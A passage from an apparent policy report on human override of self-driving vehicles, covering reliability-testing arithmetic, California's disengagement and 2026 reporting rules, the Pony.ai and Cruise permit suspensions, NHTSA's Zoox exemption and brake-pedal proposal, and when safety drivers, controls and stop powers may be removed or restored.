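For 99% reliability, this gives −2.996 / −0.01005, or about 298.1, so testers need 299 trials with no failures. The table also compares how long it takes to test a button, at two minutes a trial, and operators, at one planted failure per four-hour shift.

| Reliability claimed | Trials without a failure | Time to test the button | Time to test operators |
|---|---|---|---|
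| 80% | 14 | 28 minutes | 56 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 2 hours | 236 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 10 hours | 1,196 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 100 hours | 11,980 hours |

The last row shows the level that U.S. regulators require of rocket termination systems. A company can test a button to that level in a few weeks, but testing operators to the same level would take one person about six years full-time.

If one trial fails, the company needs 473 trials in total to claim 99%, and it can't simply discard the failure as a fluke. The trials must also resemble real use, because pressing one car's button 299 times on a dry afternoon is little evidence that the override will work in the rest of the fleet in winter.

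Testing a button is an even weaker test of the person pressing it, because the tester has already told that person when to press. If the button works 99.9% of the time and the driver notices 80% of dangerous failures, the override works in about 79.9% of those failures, and a perfect button would raise that only to 80%.

People also violate the formula's assumptions because they differ from one another, get tired, and become more alert after a planted failure. A company should therefore test many operators a few times each instead of testing its best one repeatedly. If 20 operators each face one planted failure and 17 catch it, the observed rate is 85%, but the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 66%. That result is still much more useful to a regulator than a certificate of training.

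### Checklists and empirical tests

The EU's AI Act raises the same problem for software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether human oversight meets the Act's requirements. It offers arguments but no experiment.

An auditor using a checklist confirms that a stop button exists, that the overseer is trained, and that somebody has warned the overseer about trusting the system too much. In an empirical test, researchers measure whether overseers detect and correct the system's errors while monitoring it for a set period.

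A checklist is easy to complete, but an organisation can satisfy every item without having effective oversight. Empirical tests measure effectiveness directly, but they take time and need people who know how to run such studies. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and a reliable conclusion may require several studies. Langer and colleagues also point out that small companies may struggle to tell whether they comply. If the standards stay vague, though, almost any arrangement could pass, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best possible.

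One suggestion is to combine the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. This is sensible, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. An auditor with a checklist would have approved the marked stop button at Davis station, which no rider pressed. A regulator should therefore require an empirical test whenever a missed intervention could seriously hurt someone, even if the checklist results look good.

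Human oversight is also easier to test in test vehicles than in most of the systems the Act covers, because researchers can see whether the car hits the dummy on a test track. To test the oversight of a hiring program, they first have to agree on what a fair decision is, and definitions of fairness conflict.

### California's disengagement reports

During a trial, the regulator needs evidence from the road. From 2014, California required companies to report each year on "disengagements" of the automated system. The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as deactivations after a detected failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles later described the reports as covering every deactivation, including routine ones, but the regulation covered only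 those two kinds. Each company had to judge which takeovers safety had required, and two companies could judge the same event differently.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although they made it easy to divide miles by disengagements and rank the companies. The reports omitted testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as any driving under a deployment permit, so a company that did its hardest testing in Texas could have looked better than one that did it in San Francisco.

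Worse, inattentive drivers could make a company's record look better. In the earlier illustration, an immature system has 20 dangerous failures and 50 needless takeovers per 100,000 miles. If drivers catch 16 of the failures and the company reports every takeover, it reports 66 disengagements. If the drivers lose concentration and catch only eight, it reports 58, or 12% fewer, even though uncaught failures rise from four to 12.

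#### What replaced them

The 2026 rules replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures. Companies also report their mileage, so the DMV can calculate rates.

| Report | What counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents reliable driving | Failures the driver doesn't notice |
| Hard braking | Braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Hard braking on slower streets |
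| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it | Long stops that the car ends by itself |
| Crashes | Crashes that companies must report to NHTSA | Near misses |
| Police notices | An officer alleges a traffic violation | Violations that no officer sees |

According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), crash reports began immediately, and monthly reports on the other measures for test vehicles began in August. Companies must pass on a police notice within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review.

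Under the new rules, a company must report a system failure even if its simulations predict that the car would have been safe without a takeover. But the report still covers only failures to which a driver responded. If the driver misses a failure and the car doesn't hit anything, the DMV may never learn of it, so inattentive drivers can still make a company look better.

The braking reports may reveal some problems that drivers miss. California DMV's January 2026 draft, *Express Terms*, would have the reports name the object that triggered the braking, with "no recognized object" as an option. This would help identify cars that brake for nothing. But the draft covers only braking by the automated system, so the reports would not include a safety driver's emergency stop.

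The same document contains an earlier proposal to keep disengagement reports and sort them by cause. One category was for takeovers made simply because the driver judged them appropriate, so precautionary takeovers would still have been counted. The California DMV says stakeholders wanted the narrower measure because reporting routine deactivations could be a burden.

None of the new reports routinely includes the driver's reaction time. The DMV can request sensor data and driving commands from the 30 seconds before a failure, so it could investigate individual cases. A better permit would require companies to report reaction times every month, along with the share of planted failures their operators catch.

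### When a trial goes wrong

California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit on 19 November 2021, three weeks after the crash in Fremont. The suspension took effect immediately and covered ten cars. It was the state's first suspension of such a permit, according to The Robot Report. *California halts Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after accident* reported that it was unclear what aspect of the crash had prompted the suspension.

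Pony.ai corrected the code on the evening of the crash and updated every affected car the next day. This fixed the false alarm, but before letting the company return, a regulator should also have asked to see what the car would do if the system shut down for a good reason. In February 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the system had a safety defect, and the company filed its recall report.

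Pony.ai then lost its permit to test with drivers, which left it with no testing permit in California. The Robot Report says the DMV had concerns about the driving records of three of the company's 71 safety drivers. Driving records are easy to check, but a clean one is weak evidence that a driver will notice a silent failure. The DMV's concerns matter more as a sign of how carefully the company supervised its drivers.

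On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, 22 days after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the department cited safety concerns and the company's failure to disclose full details of the collision. The suspension still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver.

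Withholding details affects more than one investigation, because a regulator relies on the company's records for nearly every decision about its permit. California now requires test vehicles to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form nobody can alter. A permit should also require data from the minutes after a collision, because a recording that ended at the collision would have missed the dragging.

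#### Conditions for return

When California suspended these permits, its rules required a company to stop testing until the DMV verified that the company had corrected the problem. Read literally, the 2026 rules are weaker, because a company must stop only until it "has described how the deficiencies" have been addressed. Oddly, the rules are stricter about lifting a mere restriction, since the DMV must be satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

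Similarly, Perez found that none of the binding stop requirements he studied in AI laws fully specifies when a system may resume. A good condition for resuming would require the company to recreate the failure under controlled conditions, show that the override now works, and repeat any acceptance tests that its changes could affect.

Short of suspending a permit, the DMV can also reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the car. It must normally give 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV can finish investigating. Officials may be more willing to put a driver back in the car for a few weeks than to halt a whole programme on early evidence.

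That option requires a car with driving controls. In Tesla's Cybercab, the DMV could require only support staff.

### Signs that an override exists only on paper

An inspector should be suspicious in any of these cases:

- The company can prove that the stop signal arrived, but not where the machine came to rest.
- Nobody has triggered the stop while the AI was running at full speed or in the middle of a task.
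- The engineers who built the override took the tests, and the people who work the night shift did not.
- The last test came before the current version of the software.
- Operators need a supervisor's approval to stop the system, or lose a bonus if they do.
- Takeovers have fallen sharply, and nobody has checked the recordings for failures that the operators missed.
- The company can't name a test result that would have made it postpone the trial.

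The inspector can check some of this quickly by arriving unannounced at the test track and asking whoever is on shift to stop the car.

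## When the override can be removed

People call a vehicle driverless whether a company has removed the safety driver, the steering wheel and pedals, or everyone's power to stop the vehicle. Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver but still have a wheel and pedals. Tesla tested its Cybercab in Austin without those controls but with a safety monitor aboard.

Most rules for driverless vehicles let a company remove the driver, and sometimes the controls, but keep somebody's power to intervene.

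| Rules | What may be missing | Human power that remains |
|---|---|---|
| California, driverless testing | Driver | Remote staff must be able to stop each car |
| Germany, approved operating areas | Driver | A technical supervisor can deactivate the vehicle |
| Japan, Level 4 services | Driver | A supervisor must end the trip if the monitoring equipment fails |
| Zoox's federal exemption | Driver and driving controls | NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop operating |
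| Nevada, fully autonomous vehicles | Driver | None named in the testing provisions |

American states regulate drivers, and the federal government regulates equipment. New York, for example, still requires a person behind the wheel. A fully self-driving vehicle doesn't need NHTSA's approval if it has the human controls that federal standards require (Carrier Management, 2026). A company can therefore remove the driver where state law allows it, but it usually needs a federal exemption to remove the brake pedal.

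### Federal rules on driving controls

NHTSA has finished only part of its work on cars without driving controls. Its final rule, *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), changed 13 standards on how well vehicles protect people in a crash. It also limited the occupant-protection standards to vehicles designed to carry people. It did not remove the requirement for a brake pedal.

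The rule also defined "manually operated driving controls", a term that later proposals rely on. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026) repeats the definition, which describes a system that an occupant can use for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the vehicle's steering or speed. A joystick within reach would count, but a stop button presumably would not, because it doesn't give sustained control. A manufacturer should therefore be able to fit a stop button without having to meet all the rules for cars that people drive.

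#### Nuro, General Motors and Zoox

Until NHTSA changes its standards, a manufacturer can ask for a temporary exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro received one in 2020 that let it leave the mirrors and windscreen off a small delivery vehicle. The vehicle travelled at no more than 25 mph and carried no people, so it posed much less risk than a robotaxi.

General Motors wanted to build the Origin, a passenger vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. It ended the project in 2024, partly because of uncertainty over the federal rules on manual controls, according to TTNews' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Another reason was probably that Cruise, the subsidiary that was supposed to operate the Origin, had lost its California permits for driverless cars in October 2023.

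Zoox originally certified that its robotaxi met the federal standards even though it had no brake pedal. NHTSA investigated. In August 2025 it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and required the company to hide or remove its claims of full compliance, according to NHTSA's notice closing the investigation. The exemption did not allow Zoox to charge for rides.

On 30 July 2026, Zoox received an exemption from parts of eight standards. The exemption also allows commercial service and lasts until 31 July 2028. NHTSA (2026) granted it on the basis that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant one and that requiring full compliance would keep it off the market. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026) calls it the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without driving controls.

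The conditions keep people involved. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that all remote operators must be in the United States. The cars can't run in bad weather, and children under eight can't ride without an adult. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and report each month on events such as disengagements and traffic citations. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and a "kill switch" condition lets it order every vehicle to stop operating if it finds an imminent safety risk.

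This fleet-wide order is useful if a fault affects every car, but it can't replace a remote employee's power to stop one car. Someone has to identify the risk before NHTSA can act, and by then a car that has misread a cyclist may already have hit them. The order should also let moving cars park first, because hundreds of cars stopping in the road at once could block ambulances.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". An automated driving system can fail to brake even when the brakes themselves are excellent. NHTSA can expand Zoox's permission as the technology matures, so the exemption works much like a staged permit, even though it covers commercial service.

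#### What is final and what is proposed

In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to exempt vehicles without driving controls from the requirement for a gear display and from the standards on windscreen wipers and defrosters. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes these changes as incremental. They make sense because a passenger who can't change gear, for example, has no use for a gear display. A proposal on tyre placards followed in April, and one on brake controls in June.

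| Federal action | Status |
|---|---|
| Crash protection in vehicles without driving controls | Final since March 2022 |
| Zoox's exemption | In force until July 2028 unless NHTSA revokes it |
| Gear display, wipers and defrosters | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Tyre placard | Proposed in April 2026 |
| Brake controls | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed on 26 August |
| Rear visibility, stability control and sun visors | On the July 2026 agenda |
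| Standards for how well automated systems drive | On the July 2026 agenda, with no proposed rule |

The item in the last row is the most important for safety and the furthest from completion. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), NHTSA is unlikely to finish it under the current administration. The agency may therefore stop requiring controls for a human driver before it has a standard for the software that replaces that driver.

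NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed in January 2025 that would have offered companies possible exemptions in return for more reporting. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA expected few companies to join. The National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be mandatory. The conditions on Zoox's exemption serve some of the same purposes, but such conditions apply only to companies that need an exemption. If NHTSA finishes changing its standards, companies may no longer need exemptions, and the agency would lose this way of attaching conditions.

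### The brake-pedal proposal

The federal brake standard requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Under the June proposal, these requirements would apply only to vehicles with driving controls. In vehicles without them, onboard systems would have to operate the brakes. A company could still give remote staff a stop command, but a signal from outside the vehicle could not be the only way to brake.

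The required stopping distances would stay the same. The measurement starts when someone applies force to the brake pedal, but in a car without a pedal it would start when the system sends the electronic command to brake. That is a fair test of the brakes, but it can't show whether the software would send the command in time. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA acknowledges that the proposal doesn't address whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation.

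NHTSA gives two reasons for removing the pedal. A vehicle that no human will ever drive doesn't need one, and a pedal could be dangerous because of "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". A child playing with the pedal at 65 mph could cause the car behind to crash. Google had made a similar argument about turn signals a decade earlier.

Under the decision rule, a pedal could easily do more harm than good in a public robotaxi, but the same is not true of a test car with a trained safety driver. The proposal would still let companies keep pedals in their prototypes, and a state that requires a safety driver should not treat the proposal as evidence that test cars don't need pedals.

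The risk of misuse is a good reason not to give passengers direct control of the brakes, but a much weaker reason to deny them a standard way to ask the car to stop. NHTSA told Jalopnik that it expects manufacturers to provide some way to do this, probably in different forms (*NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous Passengers*, 2026). In the proposal, the agency takes "no position at this time" on how a passenger should make the request or how the car should respond. It plans to rely on its power to act against safety defects for now and address the question later in performance standards.

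The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* argues that NHTSA should have used the proposal to develop a failsafe for passengers. This is a fair criticism. Riders at Davis station failed to use a marked stop button on an escalator, and passengers may do even worse if every robotaxi has a different stop button. The proposal would require a brake-failure warning visible from every seat, so passengers could learn that the brakes had a fault but have no standard way to ask the car to pull over.

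The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents officials who license drivers and enforce vehicle safety laws, filed a broader objection. It wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency crews and, before changing the standard, to settle how on-board braking and passenger stop controls will work together. It agrees that remote braking should not be the only braking method, and says anyone controlling a vehicle remotely should hold the appropriate driving credentials.

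AAMVA is right about the order of work, but a brake pedal alone wouldn't help a firefighter much, because moving a stalled car also requires a way to steer it and release its parking brake. NHTSA could require one standard button that signals the car to pull over, another that stops it where it is, and a protected control that lets emergency crews move it. These would address most of AAMVA's concerns without giving every passenger a brake pedal.

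### What California's test miles can show

California requires three permits in turn: one for testing with a safety driver, one for testing without a driver, and one for deployment. At each testing stage, a company must drive at least 50,000 miles for most light vehicles, 500,000 for heavy trucks, or 10,000 for low-speed vehicles. It must also submit a safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to help review. No other state requires a specific number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*.

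A company with 20 cars averaging 20 mph for eight hours a day could cover 50,000 miles in about 16 days. Even if it had no serious crashes, that record would be weak evidence about rare ones. The 95% confidence limit used earlier, three divided by the number of miles, comes from the chance of no crashes in n miles. If crashes are independent and the true rate is r per mile, that chance is about e^(−rn), which is 5% when r is about 3/n.

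For 50,000 miles, the limit is one serious crash every 16,700 miles, and for 500,000 miles it is one every 167,000. Human drivers do much better than either limit on average. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, uses American figures for 2013 of 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Miles without the event | Highest rate still consistent with the record | Comparison |
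|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One every 3,300 miles | California's minimum for low-speed vehicles |
| 50,000 | One every 16,700 miles | California's minimum for most light vehicles |
| 500,000 | One every 167,000 miles | California's minimum for heavy trucks |
| 1.6 million | One every 526,000 miles | Human rate of reported crashes |
| 3.9 million | One every 1.3 million miles | Human rate of reported injuries |
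| 275 million | One every 92 million miles | Human rate of deaths |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Showing that a car caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. No company could do this before removing its safety drivers, so a regulator that demanded statistical proof about deaths would effectively ban driverless cars.

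California's thresholds can still catch very bad systems. The immature system in the earlier illustration has 20 dangerous failures per 100,000 miles, so a company should see about ten in 50,000 miles. The mature system has 0.5 per 100,000, so the company would most likely see none. The DMV could tell the two systems apart if it counted the failures that safety drivers caught as well as the crashes.

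Separating a mediocre system from a good one is harder. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had about one crash every 57,000 miles. A fleet with that rate would have a 42% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash, but less than one chance in 6,000 of driving 500,000. The higher threshold therefore screens out mediocre systems much more reliably. A heavy truck can do enough damage to justify it, since a 36-tonne truck has 18 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at the same speed.

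A mileage threshold alone doesn't require a clean record, and it counts easy miles as much as hard ones. The first 50,000 miles also measure the software and safety driver together. In its safety case, the company has to address what the road miles can't show, using simulation, track tests and an analysis of how the vehicle can fail. It should also explain why the miles resemble the driving it wants permission to do. For instance, 500,000 miles on quiet interstates would be poor evidence about a truck's behaviour beside a school.

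The threshold should also limit how much driving the next permit allows. If a company has driven 50,000 miles without a serious crash, its true rate of serious crashes could still be as high as one every 16,700 miles. At that rate, ten cars driving 100 miles a day each would have a serious crash about every 17 days, and 500 cars would have three a day. The true rate is probably much lower, but the company could collect the missing evidence with ten cars before putting 500 on the road.

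Congress could make these thresholds harder to keep. According to Sidley, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would bar states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. It would also prevent federal standards from requiring manual controls in vehicles designed only for automated driving. States might then have much less power to require a safety driver again.

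### The record of driverless fleets

Waymo has driven enough miles without safety drivers to allow useful comparisons with human drivers. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or death.

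This is strong evidence that removing a safety driver can be reasonable once a system is mature. Waymo employees did the analysis, and the human crash rates depend on estimates of how many crashes people fail to report. But the analysis would have to be far off for an 85% reduction to really be an increase. The estimate for serious-injury crashes is less precise than the others because there were so few of them.

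Even if a fleet had no fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, by the arithmetic above its true rate could still be as high as one every 19 million miles, almost five times the death rate for human drivers. At 127 million miles, the total behind Waymo's more recent claim, the limit would still be about one every 42 million. These figures suggest only that crashes causing injury provide much more evidence than deaths do, not that Waymo's cars are deadlier than human drivers.

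The study covered city streets, not freeways. A regulator could accept it for the streets where Waymo collected the evidence and still require a driver on freeways. The study also provides little evidence about other companies' cars. Tesla can't rely on Waymo's record because its cars use different sensors and software.

Waymo's driverless cars still had remote assistants and steering wheels, so their record supports removing the person in the driver's seat, but not removing the remote assistants or the steering wheel.

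### Driverless metros

City railways began carrying passengers without drivers decades before robotaxis. Lille opened a fully automated metro in 1983, with platform doors that keep people off the track. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened a few years later, uses sensors to detect people or objects on the track at stations. Other equipment keeps the trains a safe distance apart, and staff in a control centre can stop them or cut the power.

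These railways replaced the driver partly by removing the hazards that a driver had to watch for. A train can't turn into another lane, and a cyclist can't normally ride in front of it. Automation on a closed track is therefore a better precedent for a shuttle with its own fenced lane than for a robotaxi downtown. It supports removing the safety driver earlier from some vehicles if their route keeps other people out.

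Paris converted Line 1 of its metro, which had used drivers since 1900, to driverless operation while it stayed in service. The operator first fitted platform doors, then introduced driverless trains alongside the old ones in 2011 and 2012. This let it test each part of the new system without converting the whole line at once.

Passengers on automated metros can usually still call for help or pull an emergency handle. On many lines, a train between stations continues to the next platform after someone pulls the handle, because stopping in a tunnel could make a fire or medical emergency worse. NHTSA could apply the same idea to robotaxis. If a passenger asked the car to stop while it was in a tunnel, junction or railway crossing, the car would drive clear before stopping, unless the passenger used a separate control to stop immediately.

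Metros also show why a company may want to keep driving controls after it stops using drivers. In June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the motors from receiving the command to change direction. Because the trains still had controls for a person to use, the operator could resume service within days with drivers aboard. Driverless running returned about three months after the accident.

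### When to remove each protection

A regulator should approve the removal of the driver, the controls and the power to stop separately, because each depends on different evidence.

Before the safety driver leaves, the company should meet these conditions:

- It has named an acceptable rate of dangerous failures in advance and driven enough miles, in conditions like those of the planned service, to support it.
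- It counts failures that safety drivers caught, and uses planted failures to estimate how many they missed. If drivers catch 80% of planted failures and eight real ones, there were probably about ten.
- The driver now prevents less harm than needless takeovers cause, or the remaining benefit is too small to justify the cost.
- The remote stop, the safe state and the staffing have passed their own tests, including tests with a failed connection and a long queue.
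- The first driverless fleet is small enough that an unexpectedly high failure rate would not injure many people before the company noticed.

The required mileage depends on how many crashes happen during the test. To show that a car has no more than one reported crash every 526,000 miles, a company needs about 1.6 million miles with no crashes, 2.5 million with one or 3.3 million with two. The company should agree to this calculation before testing begins, so that it can't simply stop after a run of good luck.

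The steering wheel and pedals should usually stay in the car after the human driver is gone, so that an emergency crew can move a stuck car and the company can put a driver back. A company should be able to remove the controls once its cars have a good driverless record, emergency crews have a tested way to move the cars without them, and there is another way to supervise new software. If passengers often interfere with the controls, the company could cover or disable them during public rides but keep them available to trained staff.

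Someone should normally keep the power to stop the vehicle, because a rare software fault can still affect every car at once and the power costs little to keep once the company has a remote operations centre. The best argument against it is that an attacker could misuse the command. The company can reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide stop, while letting one trained person stop a single car. A regulator should remove the power only if tests show that, even with these protections, it creates more danger than it prevents.

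### When to restore the override

If a company replaces the driving model, the crash record from millions of miles with the old version may be useful evidence about the brakes, the staff and the roads, but it is much weaker evidence about how the new version will behave around a cyclist. An update that fixes one mistake can also introduce another.

A company can't collect all its road evidence again after every update. Suppose it has 3,000 robotaxis and puts a new version in 150 of them. At 100 miles a day each, those cars would need more than three months to cover 1.6 million miles. If the company installed the version in all 3,000, they would cover the same distance in less than a week, but the whole city would be exposed to any fault.

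A permit should therefore list the changes that bring back a safety driver:

- a new or retrained model that changes how the car perceives the road or chooses its path;
- different sensors, brakes or steering hardware;
- a change to how the car handles faults or stop commands;
- a move into new conditions, such as freeways or snow;
- a serious failure that the company can't reproduce and explain.

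A new passenger menu shouldn't trigger this rule if the company can show that it doesn't affect driving. If a change does affect driving, the company could first run the new software in the background while the approved version drives. Comparing the two versions' decisions would reveal some mistakes without putting anyone at additional risk, although it wouldn't reveal how other road users would react to the new version.

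The company should then test the new version with a safety driver on the routes most likely to expose a problem, and repeat the acceptance tests that the change could affect. If the results are good, a small number of driverless cars can use the new version before the rest of the fleet. The company should keep the previous version ready and test that it can be reinstalled quickly.

A company whose robotaxis have no driving controls needs to plan, before it builds them, how it will test new software versions that need someone who can steer. It could keep several test cars with the same sensors and brakes but with removable controls, much as Google did with its 2014 prototype. If the company has no such cars, the regulator could require an attendant with a stop button and limit the robotaxis to slow roads where stopping is safe, but the attendant couldn't steer. A version that needs someone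 who can steer should stay out of the robotaxis until the company has tested it in a car with a steering wheel.
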